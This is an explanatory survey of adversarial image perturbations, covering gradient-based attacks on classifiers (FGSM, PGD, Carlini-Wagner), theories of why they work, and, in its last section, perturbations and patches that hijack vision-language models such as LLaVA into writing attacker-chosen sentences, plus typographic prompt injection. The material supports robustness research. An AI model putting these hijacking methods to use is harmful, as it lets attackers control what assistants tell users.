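# Adversarial image perturbations that make generative models produce chosen outputs, and how far the method carries to text, sound and action

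## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what is it added to?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, calculated to alter its output. In the best-known kind, an attacker changes the brightness of pixels in a digital photograph by amounts that are hard to notice. A program that labelled the original correctly then gives the altered copy a wrong label, sometimes one the attacker chose. Researchers have tried the same kind of change on newer models that write text about a photograph, edit it, or move a robot arm in response to it.

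*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. If the sample is a photograph, the altered photograph is the adversarial example, and the perturbation is the difference between it and the original (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The attacker does not change the model. Attacks that tamper with the training data or the model's internals belong to a separate family, called poisoning.

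### A photograph as numbers

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, and each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Many image models take a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Programs usually divide each number by 255 before use, so researchers state the size of a change as a fraction of 255.

A classifier performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations on those values, using fixed numbers, called weights, that were set during training. It produces one score for each label on a fixed list of 1,000. A last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. For this photograph, "banana" might get 0.92 and "toaster" less than 0.001.

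Anyone who holds the weights can calculate how the "toaster" score would change if the red value of one pixel rose slightly. The result is a number whose sign gives the direction of the change and whose size gives its strength. The gradient is the list of these numbers, one for each of the image's 150,528 values. If three of its entries are +0.4, −0.1 and 0, an attacker who wants "toaster" raises the first image value, lowers the second and leaves the third alone. Developers already compute gradients to adjust the weights during training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. One backward pass through the network produces all 150,528 entries, so finding the gradient takes little computation.

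The gradient is also accurate only near the current image, because the slopes are different after a larger change. Attackers therefore change the image slightly, recompute the gradient and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard procedure for doing this while keeping the total change within a limit. Vassilev and colleagues point out that images suit these methods because their domain is continuous, so a pixel's brightness can go up or down by a small amount.

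### From a photograph to a sentence

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides such models into three parts: encoders that turn each input into lists of numbers, a fusion step that combines the lists, and a decoder that produces the output. LLaVA, an open assistant introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is among the simplest examples of this design.

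Its vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, cuts the picture into square tiles 14 pixels on a side, so an image 224 pixels wide and high gives 16 × 16 = 256 tiles. (The literature calls these tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to the adversarial patches described later.) For each tile, the encoder outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that region of the image. A small component called the projector then converts each embedding into a list of the same length as the ones the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA the projector was a single matrix; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it as a small neural network. The language model receives the banana photograph as a series of word-like items in the same sequence as the user's question.

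The language model then writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, selects one and appends it to the sequence, so each step is a classification with the vocabulary as the list of labels. Every stage from the pixels to the scores is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can use the gradient to compute how each of the 150,528 values affects the chance that the next token is "toaster". Vision-language-action models, which control robots, output movements instead of text.

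LLaVA's developers trained the projector first, then the projector and the language model together. According to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the vision encoder stayed frozen in the first stage and was not among the parts tuned in the second. LLaVA's encoder is therefore the publicly available CLIP model, unchanged. Jain and colleagues argue that encoders of this sort carry their known weaknesses into the models built on them, and that a misleading embedding affects everything downstream. An attacker may well have gradients for an assistant's vision encoder without having its language model.

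### Budget, aim and access

Researchers limit how much a perturbation can change the image, because otherwise an attacker could replace the banana with a picture of a toaster. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is written ε. It usually caps the change to each value in the image, often at ε = 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 could then end up anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 could fall only to 0, the minimum. Most people would notice nothing on a busy photograph, but the same change can show as faint grain on a clear sky or a white wall.

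The cap on a perturbation's size is a convention. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that it assumes a small enough change leaves the true content of the picture the same, so a new answer must be a mistake. They call this kind of limit "highly limited" as a description of real threats, since a real attacker doesn't have to respect it. They still defend it because it is exact, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions.

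With a budget in place, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Let X be the photograph, δ the perturbation and F the model, and let L be a loss, a number that is small when the output matches a stated answer and large when it does not. Jain and colleagues give the two standard forms, which for the banana come to:

- Targeted: choose δ to minimise L(F(X + δ), "toaster").
- Untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(F(X + δ), "banana").

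In both cases no entry of δ may exceed ε in either direction.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, which could be any of 999 labels on a list of 1,000, while a targeted attack needs one particular label. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) restricts its experiments to untargeted attacks because they are easier. The difference in difficulty is much larger for a model that writes text, because there are countless wrong ways to describe a banana and a targeted attacker may want one exact sentence.

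Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be a probability for every label or just the final answer, and may face a limit on the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Definitions of white-box access vary. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data, whereas *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists the architecture, weights and gradients, which are enough to calculate the perturbation.

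*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* calls white-box access unrealistic against most deployed systems, whose owners guard the weights closely. It is normal for LLaVA and other open models, which anyone can download. An attacker who faces a closed model can still compute a perturbation on an open one, called the surrogate, and submit the result to the closed model. If the perturbation works there too, it has transferred.

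Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 works on attacks against multimodal models and count 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as grey-box and 9 as mixed. The black-box count can include transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation with full access to a different model's gradients and then uses it on the target.

### Perturbation, patch and readable text

Reports on "adversarial images" often run together three quite different things that someone can do to the banana photograph.

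An adversarial perturbation in the strict sense may change any of the image's 150,528 values, but none by more than ε. A person comparing the original and perturbed images sees a banana on a table in both.

An adversarial patch changes only one region of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel there may change. A square of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of the image, and the attacker may set each value in it anywhere from 0 to 255. The attacker still calculates the pattern from gradients, but doesn't try to hide it, and can print it as a sticker. The result is garish, so a bystander would notice it, though perhaps not guess its purpose. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed theirs to work in any scene and anywhere in the camera's view. When they put a printed "toaster" sticker on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence.

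An attacker can mislead a model with readable text, without calculating a perturbation. If someone writes "toaster" on a slip of paper and photographs it beside the banana, a model may answer "toaster" because it has processed the word as evidence about the object. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) calls this a typographic attack and presents a collection of 1,162 real photographs of such attacks. The text can also be an instruction, such as "describe this as a toaster". *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "visual prompt injection" and "typographic attack" for the same thing, which is unhelpful because a misleading label and a written command exploit different abilities of the model. Both kinds of text are plainly visible and depend on the model's ability to read.

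Only a whole-image perturbation can be called "near-invisible", and only when ε is small. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) argues that patches can be less conspicuous, because noise over the whole image changes nearly every pixel, and an attacker who sees only the model's final answers tends to need more of it. That is a reasonable point about heavy noise, but it doesn't show that patches are invisible.

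The distinction also matters when reading surveys. Jain and colleagues find that 58 of their 65 works involve images or video, but that count includes text rendered as pictures and poisoned training data, so it doesn't show how common near-invisible attacks are. *REVAL* (2025), a set of tests for VLMs, is clearer because it scores calculated noise and misleading text separately.

### How to read a success rate

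Studies usually sum up an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that count as successes. This rate means little without the answers to a few questions.

The criterion for a successful attack varies. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, any wrong label may count. For a VLM, success may mean producing the exact target sentence, a sentence that contains the target word, or text that another program rates as similar to the target. The patch study on hard-label models uses similarity thresholds of 0.8 for targeted attacks and 0.6 for untargeted ones, so an output can pass without matching the target word for word.

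The number of attempts is also part of the definition, because an attack that nearly always fails can get a near-perfect score if the study counts the best of several hundred answers. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with p = 0.01 and K = 392, where this probability is 98%.

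Then there is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an output qualifies. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, purely because the judge errs in different directions on the two.

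A success rate from a white-box test applies to attackers who have the model's weights, and does not carry over to a closed model. Carlini and colleagues make a related point about defences, that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. For a transfer result, it helps to check how closely the surrogate model resembled the target, especially whether the two shared a vision encoder.

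An attack's reported success rate can include errors that the model would have made anyway. Suppose a classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 photographs with no attack and 500 after an untargeted one, for a reported rate of 50%. If the original 200 are among the 500, the attack caused 300 new errors among the 800 photographs that the classifier had right, a rate of 37.5%. Carlini and colleagues note that some studies count only images that the model first classified correctly and others do not, and they ask researchers to always report accuracy without an attack.

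Results for generative models need the same correction, which can be large. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study of attacks that try to make chatbots comply with requests they should refuse. They submitted the requests unaltered to one language model, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable, and counted a request as a success if any of 50 answers complied. The success rate was 83% without any attack. The correction is smaller for a targeted attack with an unusual target, since a VLM will seldom call a banana a toaster without an attack. For untargeted attacks on images, Carlini and colleagues recommend a further control, which is to add random noise of the same size many times and check that it succeeds less often than the calculated perturbation.

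## How can a barely visible change force a classifier to give a chosen label?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the discovery, and the comparison with random noise, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were testing the common assumption that an image very close to a correctly labelled one will get the same label. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs printed in the paper "ostrich". They picked the photographs at random, and the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps.

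The comparison with noise used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. One small neural network classified all of its training digits correctly. Calculated changes with an average distortion of 0.058 made it misclassify all of them, while random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Even at a noise strength of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

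They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label. They repeated this with different weights to find a small change that still worked. As a possible explanation, they suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", so improbable that a test set never contains one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image. They said they did not know how common the pockets were.

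### A single step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that nothing so exotic was needed. On their view, neural networks are vulnerable because over short distances they behave too much like a plain weighted sum. If so, a slow search should be unnecessary, and they replaced it with one calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

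δ = ε · sign(∇L(F(X), correct label))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image values, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero. Every value with a non-zero slope moves by the full ε, however steep the slope, because the limit applies to each value separately and changing one value less would not allow another to change more. The attack is untargeted, since it only raises the loss for the correct label.

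In the paper's printed example, a change of about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store altered the label given by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The MNIST tests used a much larger change, ε = 0.25, which is about 64 brightness steps out of 255. People can still read the digits because the originals are almost pure black and white, but the change is visible. At that setting, a simple classifier without hidden layers had an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network got 89.4% of the digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Without an attack, that kind of network had an error rate of about 1%.

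### Why small changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes its "toaster" score as a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a photograph. Each weight has size 0.001, and some are positive and some negative. With image values on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds only about 0.00003 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

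150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Now let the signs of the changes be random. Most contributions cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The aligned perturbation moves the score 388 times as far as the random one, although both change every value by the same amount. Classifiers convert scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so if the other scores don't change, raising the "toaster" score by 4.7 multiplies the odds of "toaster" against any other label by more than 100. The random perturbation changes those odds by about 1%.

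Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, changing each of n inputs by ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. If the weights are equal in size, changes that all push the score the same way move it about √n times as far as random changes do, which is only 28 times as far for a digit image of 784 pixels. A classifier with no hidden layers computes its score as a weighted sum like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and changes of ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

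The example is simpler than a real deep network. Real weights differ in size, and if a few are much larger than the rest, the advantage over random noise shrinks. A pixel already at full brightness cannot go higher. More seriously, a deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Its gradient replaces the weights, but only for the current image, because many units inside the network pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. As the image changes, units switch on or off, which changes the gradient. For a deep network, 4.7 would therefore be an estimate that gets less reliable the more the image changes.

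Depth can also magnify a change. Szegedy and colleagues calculated that each of AlexNet's eight main layers could stretch a difference between two inputs by at most a factor of 2.75 to 11, depending on the layer. Multiplied together, these factors give an upper bound of nearly 800,000 for the whole network, though a change to an actual photograph may grow far less.

The sum also covers only the "toaster" score. A perturbation that raises that score may raise the "kettle" score even more. This hardly matters to someone who wants any wrong label, but it can make a targeted attack fail.

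### Many steps towards one label

To get the label "toaster", an attacker chooses δ within the budget to minimise L(F(X + δ), "toaster"). The loss L is usually cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives "toaster". The loss is about 6.9 when that probability is 0.001 and about 0.7 when it is 0.5.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the PGD update for an untargeted attack, with a plus sign and the correct label. For a chosen label the sign reverses:

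xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(F(xₖ), "toaster")) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the image back within the budget.

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the classifier and compute the loss for "toaster".
3. Compute the gradient of that loss for every image value.
4. Move each value by α in the direction that lowers the loss.
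5. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat from step 2.

For example, suppose a red value starts at 120, with ε at 8 brightness steps and α at 2. If the slope keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection puts it back at 128. If the slope then reverses because the other 150,527 values have changed, the next step takes it to 126. The fast gradient sign method can't make that correction because it takes only one step.

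In 2017, Mądry and colleagues credited the update to an earlier multi-step version of the sign method and studied how dependable it is. For each of five examples from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they ran the untargeted attack from 100,000 random starting points. Although a network's loss is a very irregular function of its input, the final losses for any one example were close together, with no outliers. The perturbations were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones. A single image therefore seems to have many different perturbations that work about equally well, which helps to explain why the attack seldom depends on a lucky starting point.

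From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that such attacks might miss isolated perturbations that are much worse. The conjecture matters most for adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on perturbed images. A later section covers how well that works.

### The smallest change that reaches the target

PGD fixes the budget and tries to reach the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the label and looked for the smallest perturbation that reaches it. They considered only targeted attacks, with full access to the model, and minimised

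size of δ + c · f(X + δ)

where c sets the balance between the two terms. This is close to what Szegedy and colleagues had done. The main change was in f, which replaced the usual loss:

f = max( highest score of any other label − score of the target, −κ )

These are the raw scores, before the classifier turns them into probabilities. If "banana" has a score of 12 and "toaster" 5, f is 7. It falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, f stays at 0 if the score for "toaster" rises further, so the optimiser can then improve the result only by shrinking δ. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until "toaster" leads by κ.

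Carlini and Wagner found that when the loss is built on probabilities, there may be no value of c that balances reaching the target label against keeping the change small. The target's probability starts close to zero and barely responds to small changes in the image, so c has to be enormous for the attack to make progress. The slope then rises steeply, and with the same c the loss far outweighs the penalty on the size of the change. For one such loss, they measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one. Their score-based f avoids most of this problem, and a binary search over c finds the smallest value that still succeeds.

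They also rewrote every image value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any w, so the optimiser can vary w freely without producing an impossible brightness. They compared seven versions of f and three ways of keeping the image valid. The best and worst f differed threefold in quality, while the way of keeping the image valid seems to have mattered less. At the end they rounded each value to a whole brightness step, as an image file requires, and counted only attacks that still worked after rounding.

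A separate version of the attack minimises the largest change to any single value, the quantity that ε limits. They ran it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. For comparison, they also ran the one-step sign method and its repeated form, which is closely related to PGD. The table gives each attack's success rate and, in brackets, the mean largest change over its successful attempts, converted to brightness steps out of 255.

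| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 100% (1.0) | 2% (16) | 0% |
| Repeated sign steps | 100% (1.0) | 99% (2.6) | 98% (7.7) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (1.0) | 100% (1.5) | 100% (2.6) |

Any image that gets the target label counts as a success here, however large the change, so the 100% figure means little without the distortion in brackets. But those distortions are very small. The version that minimises overall distortion also succeeded every time with random targets, with an average distortion of 0.96. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception image, that would change each value by about half a brightness step.

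Carlini and Wagner claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one step, can produce any desired label. This seems too strong as a general statement, because one step fits the average for untargeted attacks, but the averages for chosen labels are 1.5 and 2.6 steps. On MNIST the same attack reached random targets every time, but it needed a largest change of 0.16, or about 41 steps, which is clearly visible.

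### Is local linearity the explanation?

The one-step method succeeded every time when any wrong label counted, but only 2% of the time when the target label was chosen at random. On a purely linear classifier, one step would work as well as many, so the slopes measured at the original photograph are evidently a poor guide to a particular distant label, even if they are good enough to move the image away from the correct one.

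The linear account still makes correct predictions. If the direction of a change is what matters, a perturbation should keep working as it grows, and adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of one digit by increasing amounts along the sign of the gradient and plotted the scores for all ten classes. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's score also rose almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But a long search had already found the adversarial version, so this result doesn't show that the gradient at the original image points toward it.

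The account also implies that a highly nonlinear model should resist the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which is confident only near stored reference points. The attack still gave it an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. However, the network is a weak classifier. When they tried to train deeper models with enough of this behaviour to resist attack, the models fitted even their training data badly.

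Mądry and colleagues found that some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, which is harder to reconcile with the linear account. Under a linear approximation, such a change should make the image easier to classify correctly, yet it led to an error. They also found that perturbations became less related to the original gradient as the allowed perturbation size grew. Linearity explains why a tiny change can be enough, but not why training produces the particular slopes that attackers exploit or why the resulting patterns look meaningless to people.

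### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns are not meaningless. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that the feature tends to agree with the label.
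- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image.

A banana's curved outline would presumably pass both tests. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of bananas might pass only the test of usefulness, since a small perturbation can erase or reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use non-robust features alongside the outline.

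They tested the idea with a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They took each image in CIFAR-10, picked a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. For example, a picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat" was labelled a cat. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

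With random target classes, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures for the two classifiers were 87.9% and 96.6%. The new classifier was never trained on a visibly correct label, so the perturbations must have carried information about how cats and dogs look in real photographs.

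This design has a possible leak. A perturbation towards "cat" might make a dog look very slightly more like a cat to people, and the new classifier could learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found that such leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. Their other version of the experiment is more convincing on this point because it uses fixed targets, so that, for example, every dog is labelled "cat". A classifier that learned the visible content would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. Accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so the classifier had learned from the perturbations even though the visible content was matched with the wrong labels.

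If this account is right, separately trained models should share weaknesses because they learn from similar data, and removing non-robust features from that data should make models harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tested the second prediction by building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an already robust model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with some resistance to adversarial perturbations.

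Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no such features and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Non-robust features are therefore one possible cause, sufficient by itself, and removing them all would not guarantee safety. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how general these features are and proposes comparing them across different ways of training a model. That seems the right test, because a pattern that helps only one kind of training is less likely to be a real property of photographs.

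### Overlapping features inside the network

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer of a network represents an image as a list of n numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that n-dimensional space. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network might represent far more than n features if few of them are active in any one image. The directions then overlap slightly, so activating one feature partly activates others, an effect called interference.

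In ordinary use the interference stays small, and a network can learn thresholds that suppress weak, spurious activations, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the interference add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "toaster" feature by 0.05, and a perturbation activates each of them at a strength of 0.2. Each adds only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to "toaster", but together they add 1. If the overlaps had random signs, the total would typically be about 0.1. This is the same weighted-sum argument as before, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

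The hypothesis predicts that successful perturbations will work through these overlaps, and that a network with less superposition will be harder to attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* traces the mechanism to a 2022 demonstration in toy models, networks small enough for researchers to know what every feature is. Nobody knows every feature of a large classifier, so the predictions are much harder to check there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses PGD for its attacks and leaves open whether networks only suppress interference or also use it.

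Superposition cannot be the whole explanation. The classifier that told 3s from 7s had no hidden layer in which features could overlap, and it still failed almost completely. Superposition also doesn't easily explain the relabelling experiment. If perturbations exploit accidents in how one network packs its features, it is not obvious why a new network should learn to recognise real photographs from them. Networks trained on similar data might pack their features in similar ways, but then the explanation also depends on the structure of the data.

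### Do people respond to the same perturbations?

If perturbations carry real information about photographs, human vision might detect some of it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* using forced choices, in which participants must pick one of two answers even if neither seems right.

In their first experiment, 38 people saw images briefly, followed by a distracting pattern, and chose between the true class and the class that the perturbation favoured, such as dog and cat. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps (ε = 32), four times the usual 8. For the control images, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but largely destroyed its effect on classifiers. People made more errors on the adversarial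 images, by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. The researchers note that such a large perturbation may have caused errors simply by hiding useful parts of the picture.

Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used budgets from 2 to 16 and let participants look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that was more like, say, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. In one experiment, one version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. People chose the version that classifiers favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The excess was also 5 to 7 points when the two perturbations aimed at different classes, and 3 to 5 points when one made a true cat more cat-like and the other less. The excess grew with ε.

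These effects on people are small, and the later experiments did not require anyone to mistake one object for another, whereas the same kind of attack makes a classifier change its answer. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to statistical regularities in natural images that affect both people and networks. That would fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues, if amended to allow that people are at least somewhat sensitive to the fragile patterns.

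Earlier evidence pointed the other way. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images. That agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and the method of attack. Much of what remained looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour. Comparing two versions of one photograph, with a mirrored perturbation as the control, removes some of those clues. But people still have to choose an answer, and a bias of a few points in a forced choice is weak evidence about what they would notice in ordinary viewing.

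## Can a perturbed image make a language model write a chosen text?

A classifier outputs a single label, whereas a vision-language model generates text one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones. To make the model describe a photograph of a banana as "This is a toaster.", an attacker needs one perturbation that produces the right token at every step. Researchers with full access to open models can do this fairly reliably for a sentence, but they have had less success with subtler aims, such as a consistent false claim or a cheerful tone.

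### One loss for a whole sentence

Suppose the target has five tokens: "This", "is", "a", "toaster" and the full stop. The probability of the sentence is the product of the five tokens' probabilities, each given the image, the user's question and the tokens before it. If each token has a probability of 0.01 with the unaltered photograph, the sentence has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If a perturbation raises each token's probability to 0.9, the sentence's probability rises to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

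Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to optimise. The attacker adds up the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | X + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the target, and X + δ is the perturbed photograph. In the example, L falls from 23.0 to 0.53. The attacker can lower L with PGD, as with a classifier.

The formula conditions each token on the preceding tokens of the target, regardless of what the model would have written by itself. Researchers call this shortcut teacher forcing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, explain that the alternative, computing gradients through the model's own output, is prohibitively slow because the tokens must be generated one at a time. Teacher forcing gives all five probabilities in a single pass through the model. But if the model starts its answer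 with "The" instead of "This", the other four probabilities no longer apply to its answer, because they are conditioned on "This" as the first word.

### Each token only has to rank first

Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the token with the highest score. If "This" ranks first, the model writes it, and the second step starts from the context the attacker used in the calculation. The same holds at every later step, so the model writes the whole target as long as each target token scores higher than every other token at its step. Wang, Liu and colleagues express this condition as a margin, the score of the target token minus the highest score of any other token, which must be above zero at every step. Carlini and Wagner built their attack on classifiers around the same difference.

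Greedy decoding can therefore produce a sentence every time even if the sentence has a low probability. If each of the five tokens has a probability of 0.4 and no other token exceeds 0.3 at any position, the sentence's probability is only 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, but greedy decoding always produces it. If the first four tokens instead have a probability of 0.99 each and the full stop has 0.45, just behind a comma at 0.5, the sentence's probability rises to 0.43 and its loss falls from 4.6 to 0.84, but greedy decoding picks the comma.

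Many chat programs instead draw each token at random according to its probability. The first sentence would then appear about 1% of the time and the second about 43%, so a success rate depends on how the model was set to choose its tokens. It also depends on the target's length. At 0.9 per token, a 20-token target has a probability of 0.12, and each token would need about 0.974 to bring the total back to 0.59. For an exact match, the model must also produce a special end token right after the last word.

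### Exact sentences

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, tried to use an image to make LLaVA, with a 13-billion-parameter language model, answer everything with one fixed sentence inviting the user to download a guide. They summed the loss over many questions from a set of 52,000 written instructions, as well as over tokens, so that the image would not depend on any one wording. They then rounded the image to whole brightness steps and tested it with 1,000 instructions they had held back. An answer counted only if it matched the target exactly, apart from blank space at either end.

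At ε = 8/255, the model produced the sentence for 99% of the held-out instructions, and at 4/255 it did so for 94%. At 2/255 the rate was zero, the same as for the original image. The drop may be so abrupt because one wrong token is enough to prevent an exact match. A working perturbation may also exist at 2/255, but the search, which ran for at most 12 hours on one processor, didn't find it.

An adversarial patch in a fixed position also worked. A 60-by-60-pixel patch, covering about 7% of the image, succeeded 95% of the time, while a 40-by-40 patch never succeeded. A patch that had to work anywhere in the image needed to cover about half of it to reach 98%.

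In a harder test, the model had to copy the user's words into a fixed template, so the correct output was different every time. The success rate was 96% with a perturbation limit of 32/255, 73% at 8/255 and 80% at 4/255. A smaller limit cannot make the task easier, so success rates must vary by several points between runs of the search.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, took the same aim to four open models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA) changes the optimiser. They report that PGD failed to produce exact outputs on LLaVA for randomly paired questions and images. They blame approximation errors at each step of the optimisation, and the projection, which cuts values off abruptly at the edge of the budget. VMA avoids the projection with much the same device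 that Carlini and Wagner used to keep brightness values valid. It writes each image value as

lowest allowed value + σ(z) × (highest allowed value − lowest allowed value)

where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1 for any z, so the image never leaves the budget. VMA also uses Adam, a standard optimiser that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each value.

In a test on Phi3, the attack without these two changes succeeded 71% of the time and took 104 iterations on average. With both, it succeeded 96% of the time and took an average of 26. The failure of PGD on LLaVA doesn't seem to be general, however. Bailey and colleagues describe their method as projected gradient descent, and Wang, Liu and colleagues got exact matches in 69% of cases with PGD on LLaVA-1.5.

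The main VMA test combined 5 prompts, 10 photographs and 10 target texts. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% depending on the model and prompt, and averaged about 91%. In one printed example, all four models respond to "Please describe the image" with the full name of the conference that published the paper.

I would not lean on that average too heavily.

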